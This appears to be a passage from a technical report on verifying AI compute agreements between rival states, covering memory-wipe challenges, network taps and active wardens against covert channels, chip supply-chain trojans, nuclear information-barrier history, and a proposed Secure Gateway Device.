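The same procedure wipes the memory, because the random data overwrites whatever was there. The working paper estimates that wiping a pod's volatile memory, the kind that loses its contents without power, takes tens of minutes. If a pod has 32 servers with 2.6 terabytes of such memory each, and the random data arrives at 400 gigabits a second, filling the memory takes about 28 minutes. If the Verifier asked for this once a month, the pod would lose less than 0.1% of its working time.

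Small amounts of cheating are harder to detect. If the Prover moves 1% of the random data elsewhere, 99 reads in 100 are still local, and the test takes only 9% to 19% longer. But 1% of this pod's memory is about 800 gigabytes, enough to store the weights of a large model. The Verifier therefore needs an accurate clock close to the server and a good estimate of how long the test takes when all the data is local.

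A memory challenge reveals almost nothing about the Prover's work, since the Prover has to clear its data first. The challenge works on existing servers, and the Verifier does not have to trust the software that answers. But the Verifier has to know how much memory the server really has, because a server with hidden extra memory could keep data there and still pass. Inspectors could open a few servers at random to check. They would also have to disconnect or wipe the storage drives, which keep their contents when the power is off. Even a perfect wipe removes only the data present at the time, so the Verifier still needs to know what enters the pod afterward.

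### On the network cables

A network tap can supply that information by recording hashes of the traffic. The Verifier does not have to trust the accelerator's maker, and the Prover can check every hash the tap sends out. The main choice is which network to tap. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an April 2026 research note by Cankaya, compares the options. It treats storage as a separate case because many data centers move files to and from their storage drives over a separate network.

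| Network | What the traffic contains | What a tap could record | Estimated cost, as a share of the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontend | Users' requests, the model's answers, operators' commands | All of it | Less than 0.01% |
| Storage | Training data, model weights, saved copies of a model during training | Probably hashes of all of it | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Backend | Intermediate results that accelerators exchange | Random samples | 0.2% to 1.5%, depending on which links |

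The frontend is cheap to tap because it carries text, which takes up little space. Cankaya considers a pod of 256 accelerators that generates 385,000 tokens a second. In one common format, the word "Hello" travels inside a message of 228 characters, most of them labels and identifiers. At 250 bytes per token, the pod sends 0.77 gigabits a second, less than a tenth of the 10 gigabits in the earlier storage example. A data center with 200,000 accelerators would send about 600 gigabits a second.

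Real traffic could be much heavier, so Cankaya also prices a system that handles 100 times as much. It needs about 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers (which convert between light and electrical signals), which would cost $885,000. That covers only materials, and engineering, installation and guards could easily cost more. Colossus 1, an xAI data center that uses the same kind of servers, cost about $9.3 billion, so the price of the parts is unlikely to decide whether states adopt frontend taps.

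The backend carries far more traffic than the frontend. If each of the 256 accelerators has a 400-gigabit link, the pod's backend can carry about 100 terabits a second, more than 100,000 times the average frontend traffic in Cankaya's example. The accelerators also cannot wait long for one another's results, so a tap must not slow the traffic. Cankaya therefore proposes splitting off part of the light in the optical fibers and recording only random samples.

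A frontend record is much easier to interpret than a backend one, because an auditor or an approved program can read a request and its answer and judge whether they break a rule. Backend traffic consists of long lists of numbers that mean little by themselves, but they identify a particular computation very precisely. An auditor can therefore use them to check whether a declared workload really ran and to rule out a hidden workload that would have had to use the link. Storage traffic falls in between, since it can reveal which model the accelerators loaded and which data they read.

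In theory, the frontend tap would be enough if the building had no other connection to the outside, because all instructions and results would have to pass through the frontend. But the Prover could hide signals in the timing or labels of ordinary traffic. An active warden would remove most of these signals, though Cankaya estimates that about 100 bits a second might still get through. Nobody has tested this estimate on real data center traffic, and Cankaya calls it the most important unknown in deciding whether frontend taps are sufficient.

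At 100 bits a second, the Prover would need about 2,500 years to smuggle a one-terabyte model in or out. But it could send about a megabyte of text a day, which is enough to command a hidden model already in the building. A memory wipe removes the hidden model, and a frontend tap makes it impractical to load another over the network. Someone could still carry one in on a drive, so the states would need guards or cameras too.

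Backend taps would provide more protection, but they cannot reach every link. A fiber is fairly easy to tap by splitting its light. Accelerators inside a rack, though, often communicate over copper cables, and tapping those requires electronics that read the signal and send it on. Some of today's racks connect 72 accelerators with copper, and larger copper-connected groups are coming. To tap these links, states would have to persuade the maker of the network switches or of the signal-boosting chips to modify its products, and Cankaya expects it would take at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

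Google's pods are harder still, because they can contain more than 9,000 accelerators. Cankaya notes that a whole frontier training run could take place inside one without sending traffic through a tap on the links between pods. At the rate in the earlier example, 9,000 accelerators would perform 10^25 operations in 32 days. The Verifier would have to rely on the frontend and storage taps or tap links inside the pod, which is harder.

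All these taps could go into existing data centers, though some fiber links would need new transceivers. Stock exchanges already use similar devices to record and time-stamp trades. But Cankaya's figures come from calculations, not from a working system in an AI data center. Confidential computing could also prevent audits of the recorded traffic. If future accelerators encrypt their traffic with keys that even the operator cannot obtain, the Prover will be unable to decrypt what a tap records.

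### How the positions combine

Baker and colleagues divide verification into six layers. One is security features inside AI chips. Two use separate devices, which are network taps (where they include FlexHEG) and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would compensate for one another's weaknesses.

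If the Prover secretly trained a model on 10,000 accelerators, it might forge the attestation from its chips, but the network taps could still record traffic that no declared workload explains. If it found a way around the taps, the power meters might show more computation than it had declared. It would also have to keep its engineers quiet. If three layers worked independently and had a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of detecting the run, there would be a 72% chance that at least one detected it.

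The layers are not fully independent, though, because the taps and the sensors both need an auditing environment to analyze what they collect. A Prover that compromised that environment could defeat both. Baker and colleagues also expect states to find ways around the technical layers until much more research is done. The layers that depend on people are closer to being ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses loyal staff and punishes those who talk.

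### What companies and governments already use

The monitoring tools already in use on AI chips have a narrower purpose. Nvidia announced the most prominent one, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service, mainly to help data center operators look after their equipment. Customers install a program that collects information such as power use, temperature, errors and how busy the chips are, then sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia said the program could not change how a chip operates and that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

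The service has since become part of American export enforcement. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in AI computing, to use it. Customers could then "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to a company statement quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The service covers more than 100,000 of Nvidia's data center chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it would penalize a customer that refused.

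Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location partly from network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Light travels about 200 kilometers through fiber in a millisecond. If a computer at a known place sends a signal and gets the chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, because the delay covers the trip in both directions. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer unless something else answers in its place. Attestation helps prevent that, so this method too depends on Nvidia's keys.

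Congress may soon make location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to attach the act to the annual defense bill, removing the last obstacle to its inclusion. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill then, although it has passed one every year for half a century.

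The bill's drafts leave the method open, allowing inspections, signed statements from companies, or signals from the chips themselves. The March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and would allow "periodic" inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence.

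The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

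These tools suit the United States, which wants to know whether an American company's chips have reached a forbidden buyer, but they would not suit a treaty between rivals. If China were the Verifier, it would have to accept Nvidia's word that a chip in an American data center was genuine and in its declared location. If China were the Prover, it would have to regularly report its data centers' activity to a company that answers to the American government. Nvidia has published the monitoring program's code, so customers can see what it collects. But this does not prove to a Verifier that the Prover runs an unaltered copy, and it does not remove the need to trust Nvidia's keys and checking service.

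Fleet Intelligence also does not provide the information needed to verify a treaty, because a chip's identity and location do not show which model it is running, and readings of power or activity give only a rough idea of the workload. The service does not cover accelerators from other manufacturers, including the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei could offer a similar service for its own chips, but the United States would have the same reasons to distrust it.

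## Why inspecting a chip does not prove it safe

A state that does not trust a rival's keys or promises cannot rely on inspecting the rival's chip instead, because a modern chip has too many parts to check and someone can alter it at many points before it arrives. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI accelerator, contains 80 billion transistors, the microscopic switches that make up a chip (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). A person who checked one transistor a second would need about 2,500 years to check them all.

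The main worry is a hardware trojan, which someone could hide in a chip during design, manufacture or packaging. A trojan can stay inactive until a rare condition occurs, so the chip passes ordinary tests. If the chip is part of a monitoring device, the Prover will fear a trojan that leaks the traffic passing through it, and the Verifier will fear one that makes the device send false hashes.

### From purchased design to delivered device

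Few companies make a whole chip themselves. *SALTY* (2025), a paper on detecting trojans, points out that Nvidia, Apple and AMD design chips and pay other companies to manufacture them. A chip therefore passes through several organizations, often in different countries, and each has some opportunity to change it.

Suppliers of ready-made designs have the first opportunity to tamper with a chip. A designer normally buys parts of the chip, such as the memory controller, from other companies as finished designs, and a supplier could hide an extra function in one of them. Engineers can look for it if they get the design's source code, but suppliers often deliver designs in a form that is hard to read.

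The next stage is layout, which turns the design into a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes how a company may send this work to an outside design house. An employee there, or compromised design software, could add or rewire a few circuits. Another program can check that the layout still performs the same logic as the original design, but it should come from a different supplier than the design software, or the same flaw could affect both.

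The drawing then goes to a foundry, a factory that uses it to make masks, which act as stencils for printing the circuits onto silicon. The foundry could alter the masks or change how it treats the silicon. To detect this, the customer can photograph the finished chip under an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the drawing.

Another factory usually puts the silicon into a protective package with external electrical connections. An AI accelerator's package also holds memory chips, so an extra component would stand out less. X-rays can reveal an added part, but they may not distinguish a genuine part from a substitute of the same size and shape. During delivery, someone could replace the whole device with a counterfeit or load altered firmware. Attestation can catch some of these changes if the manufacturer's keys are trustworthy, and seals and guards can make tampering harder.

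Most of these checks compare one stage with the stage before it, so a function hidden in a purchased design block can pass every later check. The design house includes it in the layout, the foundry manufactures it, and the finished chip matches the layout when examined under a microscope.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) examines possible attacks from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of defense, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Narrow-purpose verification hardware would be a good candidate for these checks, because a data center needs far fewer monitors than accelerators. The paper also suggests that neutral third parties could verify manufacturing without exposing companies' secrets. The United States and China would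 first have to find a third party that both considered neutral.

### What each inspection method misses

The most rigorous way to check a design is formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that the design has a stated property for every possible input. Testing every input is impractical even for a small circuit. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. But a proof covers only the property that engineers thought to state. A proof that the circuit always adds correctly does not rule out a second circuit that copies the numbers somewhere else. Large designs can also be too complex for the software to verify, and a proof about a design does not establish that the factory built that design.

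Other programs search a design for structures that look like trojans. *SALTY* presents one that uses machine learning to flag suspected trojans, then analyzes what led to each flag to remove false alarms. On more than 15 standard test designs, it performed better overall than seven other methods, and it found trojans in designs unlike those it was trained on. The results are encouraging, but the test designs are public examples for researchers. A state could spend years developing a trojan and test it against the same detection software before using it.

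Engineers can test a finished chip electrically by feeding in signals and measuring its outputs, power use and timing. The test does no damage, so they can run it on every chip. However, a trojan that waits for a rare condition may behave normally throughout the test. A few extra transistors among billions also draw so little power that ordinary variation between chips can hide them.

Small differences are easier to notice if engineers can compare each chip's behavior with that of a reference chip they know to be good, often called a golden chip. Such a chip is hard to get. If the foundry altered every chip in the same way, the reference contains the trojan too, and the comparison will find no difference. Programs such as the one in *SALTY* avoid this problem by examining the design instead of the chip, so they cannot detect a change that the foundry makes later.

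Imaging is the most direct way to find such a change. A laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time to expose the ones below, photographs each with an electron microscope, and uses software to compare the pictures with the layout. This destroys the chip, so the laboratory has good evidence about that chip but has to infer that the remaining chips are the same.

Imaging also becomes harder as circuits shrink. Puschner and others made a public set of microscope images of four chips, each from a more advanced manufacturing process than the last, and found preliminary evidence that the size of a chip's features affects how well inspectors can detect trojans. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) returns to those images.

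An attacker can put a trojan in a chip by altering only the distribution of its dopants, the small amounts of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Researchers have demonstrated such trojans, as Cankaya notes in the working paper on low-trust verification. They add no circuits and leave the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope is very unlikely to reveal them.

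Inspectors could in principle combine all of these methods, but nobody has shown that the combination works on an advanced chip. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes digital hardware with features smaller than a micron as "not presently amenable to complete physical inspection". Advanced AI chips have features far smaller than that. Ansari cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues. Its highest level includes destructive tests of hardware samples, short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring, and they consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

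A chip that perfectly matches its design could still be unsafe, because the design itself could contain an honest mistake. Ansari gives the example of SGX, Intel's older version of confidential computing. Researchers repeatedly defeated it, some by observing side effects of the computation and others by causing errors in the processor. None of these attacks required a planted trojan. A state with its own chip experts might find such a flaw first and keep it secret.

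### Taking some of the devices apart

Since the most thorough inspection destroys the chip, states can inspect only a sample. Suppose that 1 device in 1,000 contains a trojan and the Verifier takes 50 of them apart. By the sampling formula from the first section, the chance of finding an altered device is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

To raise its chance of finding a trojan to 95%, the Verifier would have to take apart about 3,000 devices, assuming the laboratory recognizes every trojan it sees.

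A Prover that wants to hide a large training run has to alter far more than 1 device in 1,000. The example data center has about 390 pods. If each has one monitor, the Prover would need to alter about 40 monitors to hide 10,000 accelerators. Taking apart 50 randomly chosen monitors would then give the Verifier a better than 99% chance of examining at least one altered monitor. If the laboratory recognized an altered monitor only one time in ten, the chance of discovery would drop to about 40%. It could be much lower if the laboratory's failures have a common cause, because a laboratory whose microscope cannot show a certain kind of change will miss it in all 50 monitors.

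Sampling protects the Prover less well. A Verifier that wants to steal a model might need only one leaky device, if that device handles the model's weights and can send them out. If 1 of the 390 monitors is leaky, taking 50 apart gives the Prover only a 13% chance of finding it. For a 50% chance, the Prover would have to order 780 monitors, take half of them apart and install the rest.

How much a Prover could hide by altering a device also depends on where the device sits in the system. Altering one pod's monitor could hide 256 accelerators, which would need about three years to perform 10^25 operations. But if one computer issues the verdict for every audit, the Prover could hide everything by altering that computer.

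Nuclear researchers have suggested a different kind of sampling for equipment that exists in only a few copies. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) outlines a scheme in which the inspectors supply multiple copies of their equipment, the state under inspection may take apart all but two, and the parties use the last two interchangeably. If one of 20 copies is altered and the last two are chosen at random, there is a 10% chance that the altered copy is one of them. If the inspectors altered all 20 copies in a way that the other side cannot recognize, taking apart 18 of them will not reveal the alteration.

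The choice of which devices to test has to be random and made after delivery. Otherwise, the supplier can send clean devices to the laboratory and altered ones to the data center. It also helps if inspectors can replace a device in use without notice, because a cheater then cannot count on removing an altered part before anyone looks at it. Cankaya suggests this for the optical parts of a monitoring system, which should be ready to go to a laboratory "at a moment's notice". But someone could bring in an altered device during each replacement, so both states would want to watch the process and test some of the new devices.

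### Three attempts at a trusted nuclear inspection device

American and Russian weapons laboratories worked on much the same problem for decades. If a treaty required states to dismantle warheads, inspectors would want to confirm that each object was a real warhead. The radiation from a warhead can show this, but it also reveals secrets about the design. To protect those secrets, the laboratories developed the information barrier, which in this case would show inspectors only a pass or a fail.

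Both sides must be able to trust such a device. The host, which owns the warhead and corresponds to the Prover, must be confident that the device leaks nothing. Arms control specialists call the process of establishing this "certification". The inspectors, who correspond to the Verifier, must be confident that a pass reflects a real measurement, and the process of establishing that is called "authentication". *Design guidelines for authentication* (Geelhood, 2001) divides authentication into confirming that the equipment is built as designed, that it works as designed, and that it has no hidden features that would let a false item pass.

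The two processes conflict. To certify the device, the host may need to examine it closely, perhaps with no inspectors present. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls this "a prime opportunity for tampering". Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host will not want to give it back, because it may still contain secret data. Kütt and Glaser (2017) point out in *Vintage computing for trusted radiation measurements* that inspectors must therefore accept a device that the host was the last to hold before the measurement and that they can never examine again.

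Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States began developing CIVET, one of the earliest information barriers, in the late 1980s. It used a high-resolution germanium detector to measure gamma rays and checked whether an object had certain agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. Inspectors were to see only whether the object had passed. CIVET ran its own software with no general-purpose operating system, so there was less code to examine. Its developers report in *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* that CIVET verified warheads and warhead components during exercises for the US Department of Energy.

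American tests of CIVET, an American device, could not show whether Russia would accept it. *Study of CIVET design* (Vanier and Sviridov) describes a project in which experts at VNIIA, a Russian nuclear weapons institute, independently evaluated CIVET's hardware and code. The experts could examine the design and the code, but they still could not be sure what was inside the chips.

Sandia National Laboratories, also in the United States, developed TRIS between 1999 and 2001. TRIS recorded the gamma rays from a warhead that both sides accepted as genuine, then checked whether other objects matched this template, instead of checking for a list of properties. Matching a template needs much less detail than measuring plutonium, so TRIS could use a simpler sodium iodide detector and take minutes where property-based systems could take hours. It had two computers in a tamper-proof box. One side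 of the system handled the secret data, and the other showed the inspectors only whether the object matched. The template was secret too, so someone had to store it between inspections in a way that satisfied both states.

The Russian laboratory VNIITF evaluated the trusted processor that Sandia had developed for this kind of work, and then set out to design its own. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) describes the concern that a device might contain a hidden switch, meaning anything that could selectively change its results. Such a device could give correct answers during every test and a false one during the real inspection. According to the paper, inspectors would find any such switch in the software if they had complete documentation and checked each instruction. Hardware would be harder to check, because the documents available to a buyer do not describe the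 actual structures in the silicon, and nobody could quickly confirm them if they did. In the extreme case, the chips might contain what the paper calls a "shadow processor", which could monitor the legitimate one and adjust its results.

For their warhead-inspection device, Kryukov and colleagues proposed buying ordinary parts on the open market from different makers, presumably so that a supplier would not know which parts to alter. They wanted circuit boards with only two layers, so that an inspector could see every connection. The device would always take the same amount of time to display its result, because the calculation time could hint at what the warhead contained. They rejected equipment that would mask stray signals with radio noise, because another transmitter in the room would make people suspicious. They still said that buying and testing parts carefully could not fully guarantee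 the absence of hidden switches. They would assume that the switches might exist and use a shielded case to stop anyone from activating them.

Many later devices were more complicated. One American system from the mid-2000s used Windows XP to process its measurements. Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway designed an information barrier together and published its hardware plans and code. This dealt with the objection that one side had designed it in secret, but its processor was still an ordinary commercial chip.

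*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes an information barrier that Princeton researchers built from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, so someone who checked one transistor a second could finish in 71 minutes. Hobbyists had already photographed the chip, worked out its entire circuit, and built a working copy from separate transistors.

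The computer sorted gamma rays by energy and combined the results into twelve groups. It then calculated how far the measurement differed from the template:

χ² = Σ (M_i − T_i)² / T_i

Here M_i and T_i are the numbers of gamma rays in group i of the measurement and the template. If the template has 10,000 in one group and the measurement has 10,200, that group adds 4 to the total. The object passes if the total over all twelve groups stays below an agreed threshold, which Kütt and Glaser set at 100 for their test. They measured a valid object 150 times and an invalid one 150 times, and the scores of the two objects were clearly distinct. Each measurement would take two to three minutes at the radiation levels they expect in an inspection. The prototype displayed its results on a monitor, but they expected a device for real inspections to use a few small lights.

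The test objects were small laboratory radiation sources rather than real warheads, but the case for the old processor does not depend on that. A 6502 has too little computing power to hide much malicious software, and it is hard to believe that a chip designer in the 1970s planted a flaw to defeat a device that nobody would think of for another forty years. This second argument works only if the chip is that old. A state could make a modern imitation, so Kütt and Glaser planned to study X-ray microscopy and ways of confirming a chip's age. The computer also needed two circuit boards with newer components, including a commercial high-voltage module that they suggested replacing with simpler parts.

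Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that almost thirty years of work had produced "no viable and widely accepted system". *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) states that the absence of backdoors in an information barrier "may never be satisfactorily proven". Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

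Some researchers have since tried to avoid digital electronics. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* describes an information barrier made of analog components, which process continuous voltages and do not run programs. In tests, the barrier distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted uranium substitute.

The nuclear record is a serious warning for AI verification, but it does not prove that a trusted device is impossible. States have never had to make a final decision about whether to trust one, because no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of another's warheads under an arms control agreement. Baker notes that on-site inspections under the treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly involved simple measurements. New START, the most recent of these treaties, allowed only basic neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was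 not nuclear. The treaties that worked avoided the hardest problem in trusting electronics, which a treaty on AI computation would probably have to solve.

### Chinese suspicions about the H20

The United States and China have already argued publicly over whether an AI chip had a hidden function. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and asked Nvidia for documents.

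A social media account reportedly linked to Chinese state television later claimed that hardware backdoors in the H20 could allow a remote shutdown, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors, and it took the same position in its August 2025 statement against kill switches, which Export Compliance Daily reported.

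The regulator's statement, as TRT World quotes it, cited no examination of an H20 and identified no suspicious circuit. China could in principle have proved its accusation by finding a backdoor and showing others how it worked. Nvidia had no comparable way to prove its denial. It could hand over design files, but China would not know whether they were complete or whether the finished chips matched them. Even if China took several chips apart and found nothing, it could still suspect the next shipment.

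Politics made the dispute harder to judge. The US government had restricted H20 sales in April and promised in July to let them resume, so China might have had commercial or diplomatic reasons to raise the issue. China also had some grounds for concern, since members of Congress were openly asking for location tracking. If one state in a treaty accuses the other of altering a monitor but cannot show the alteration, other governments will likewise find it hard to tell a real discovery from an excuse to leave the treaty.

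### How much complexity states could verify together

A small device that both states help to make should be easier to check. Harack and colleagues suggest producing monitors jointly in an older chip factory, where the manufacturing process produces larger features that are easier to photograph and compare with a layout. Experts from both states could follow the work from the first design files to the sealed package, and either state could take finished chips at random to its own laboratory. The experts could not see every process inside every machine, but anyone planting a trojan would have to hide it from the other side's experts during production and from laboratory tests afterward.

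Inspectors would also have few factories to watch. Ansari reports that, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen could make chips with processes below 14 nanometers, the generations suitable for modern AI. But the work inside those factories is extremely complicated, and their owners guard the details from competitors.

Open designs make the early stages easier to check. OpenTitan and Caliptra, for example, are published designs for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds keys and checks firmware. Both states can read every line and run their own formal checks, so neither has to rely on a supplier's description of what a block contains. Imaging and sampling would still be necessary to check that the foundry built the chip as designed.

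States can check code much more thoroughly than chips. Each can read the source code and compile it on its own computers. If the build process always gives identical output, they can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same program, then watch someone load it. This method can cover a large program, although reading the source becomes slow and people miss things. It also doesn't verify the hardware, and an altered chip might not run the program faithfully. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* presents a newer design for nuclear verification, based on the separation in TRIS, in which the hardware and firmware are supplied separately. This should make it harder for the hardware supplier to prepare a trojan for a particular program.

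The mutual verification of hardware and code that Harack and colleagues envisage would therefore be much more convincing for some devices than for others.

| Hardware | Transistors | Time to check them at one a second | What rivals could plausibly verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6502 processor | 4,237 | 71 minutes | Every transistor |
| One circuit block of an embedded off-switch | Fewer than 40,000 | 11 hours | The whole design, and images of sample chips if an older factory made it |
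| Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | 2,500 years | Selected parts of the design, and a few chips taken apart |

A network tap that only hashes traffic would have to be much more powerful than the 6502, the Apple IIe's processor, which runs at about a million cycles a second. Even if a 6502 could hash one byte per cycle, which it cannot, it would take 1,250 of them to keep up with a 10-gigabit link. Cankaya adds that the tap's optical receiver needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits. States might therefore verify the hashing circuit thoroughly and still have doubts about the receiver that feeds it data.

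One compromise is the field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. The foundry does not know what the finished device will do, which makes a targeted trojan harder to plan. Cankaya notes that manufacturers already make FPGAs with protected supply chains for uses such as air-defense communications. But buyers have few practical ways to check the blank chip, and a protected supply chain usually reassures one government or group of allies, not their rivals.

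Some people who work on secure processors are more hopeful. Flashbots, a blockchain research organization, argues in *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* that a verifiable supply chain is "within reach" and points to existing research that could supply the pieces. The research may supply them, but nobody has yet combined them into a chip that two hostile governments accept, and a government would be much harder to satisfy than most customers.

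Ansari proposes a lower standard than perfect security. Nuclear inspectors do not make cheating impossible, and for AI it might be enough if tampering were likely to leave evidence. That standard would suit the Verifier better than the Prover, because the Prover cannot undo the theft of a model even if it finds evidence of it.

Cankaya goes further and recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make general-purpose processors or AI accelerators that two rival states can both trust. Making a complex processor that even one government's own security agencies trust can take years and require expensive facilities. Cankaya instead proposes a system in which each state relies on its own digital devices, the devices check one another's results, and the only parts both states must trust are simple ones such as glass fibers.

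## How a network tap can serve two states that distrust each other

The most detailed design of this kind is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). The device combines a network tap with an active warden and would sit on the links between a data center and the outside world. Each state would rely only on its own processors and could check what the other's processors send out. So far, the device exists only as a written design and a slow software simulation.

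Both states would find an ordinary tap hard to accept. The Verifier would have no reason to believe hashes from a tap the Prover built, and a tap the Verifier built would put a foreign processor in a position to read the Prover's unencrypted traffic. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya calls the taps "a critical point of failure" for both parties. The warden fills parts of each packet with random values, and whoever picks those values could use them to send hidden messages. Engineers have built wardens before, but for a single owner who trusted the device.

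### One packet's path through the device

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to translate a sentence, and the request fits into one packet. The packet reaches the data center encrypted. A gateway inside the building decrypts it, and in many data centers it then travels on unencrypted. The Secure Gateway Device sits just behind this gateway.

The packet consists of a payload, which is the user's request, and a header, which holds the information the network needs to deliver it. The sender can choose some header fields freely, including the source port, which is the port number to which the other side sends its reply. A sender who used port 5000 for a 0 and port 5001 for a 1 could convey one bit with each request. At 1,000 requests a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. A program inside the data center that opens its own connections typically has 28,232 ports to choose from, so each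 choice could carry almost 15 bits. An auditor who examined only the payloads would not see this hidden data.

The warden therefore overwrites the free fields. It sets padding to zero, and it randomizes the source port and the number from which a connection starts counting its data. A fixed rule would be simpler, but an outsider who could predict these two numbers might be able to hijack the connection.

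The warden also has to keep the connection working. If the user's packet came from port 5001 and the warden changed this to 41877, the server will reply to port 41877. The warden looks up the original number in a table and restores it before the reply leaves. In TCP, the protocol behind most web connections, the warden also has to shift the count on every packet by the same amount, and shift it back in the returning acknowledgments. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the warden needs about 200 bytes of memory for each connection.

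The Prover can also signal by varying when packets leave. The warden removes most of this signal by holding packets in a buffer and releasing them on a fixed schedule. On a 100-gigabit link, a 10-millisecond window has room for 625,000 packets of 200 bytes. A Prover that varied only the number of packets per window could convey about 19 bits each time, or 1,900 bits a second. It could convey far more by varying the order of packets from different connections. Cankaya and colleagues would have the warden send a fixed number of packets per connection in each window, always in the same order. Idle connections would presumably need filler packets. The Prover could then signal through timing only by opening and closing connections. The buffering delay should bother few users, since a model may take about 30 milliseconds to generate a token.

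The Verifier's processor then hashes the payload but not the header, because the Prover would otherwise have to store every header as well. One hash covers an agreed number of packets. Suppose this number is 150 and each packet carries one token of a chatbot's answer. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The Prover has to record where each answer starts and stops so that it can later rebuild the same 150 packets.

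The size of the group is a compromise. For a data center with 100,000 accelerators, one hash per packet would require the Verifier to store about 200 petabytes of hashes a year. Very small groups also make it easier for the Verifier to guess the data behind a hash. One hash per month would take almost no storage, but checking it would require repeating a month of computation.

The device sends only the hash to the Verifier, over a separate fiber. The design in Cankaya's working paper leaves out a timestamp, because the last digits of a precise one could hide data. Instead, each state records when the hash arrives. The packet continues to the server, and the server's answer passes back through the device.

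Some data centers encrypt their internal traffic. In that case, the device would hash the encrypted data, and the Prover would have to store the keys so an auditing environment could decrypt the records after the keys were retired. If the Prover could choose the keys freely, it could hide messages in them too, so the two states might have to generate them together.

### Splitting the light

The device depends on passive optical splitters to let each state observe the other's processors. One common type is a pair of glass fibers with fused cores, so that light entering one fiber leaves through both. It has no software, memory or power supply, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. When the Verifier's processor sends a hash, the splitter gives one copy to each state. The light divides only after leaving the processor, so both states receive the same bits.

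Splitting the light weakens the signal on each branch. FOA's *Optical splitter*, a guide to these parts, gives a typical loss of 3.6 decibels for a two-way split, which leaves each branch with about 44% of the original light. A four-way split leaves each with about 21%. A receiver that gets too little light starts to make errors.

Splitters also generally work in both directions, as FOA's *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices* explains. A state that is only supposed to listen could therefore send light back up its branch and interfere with the other state's equipment. An optical isolator prevents this by letting light through in only one direction.

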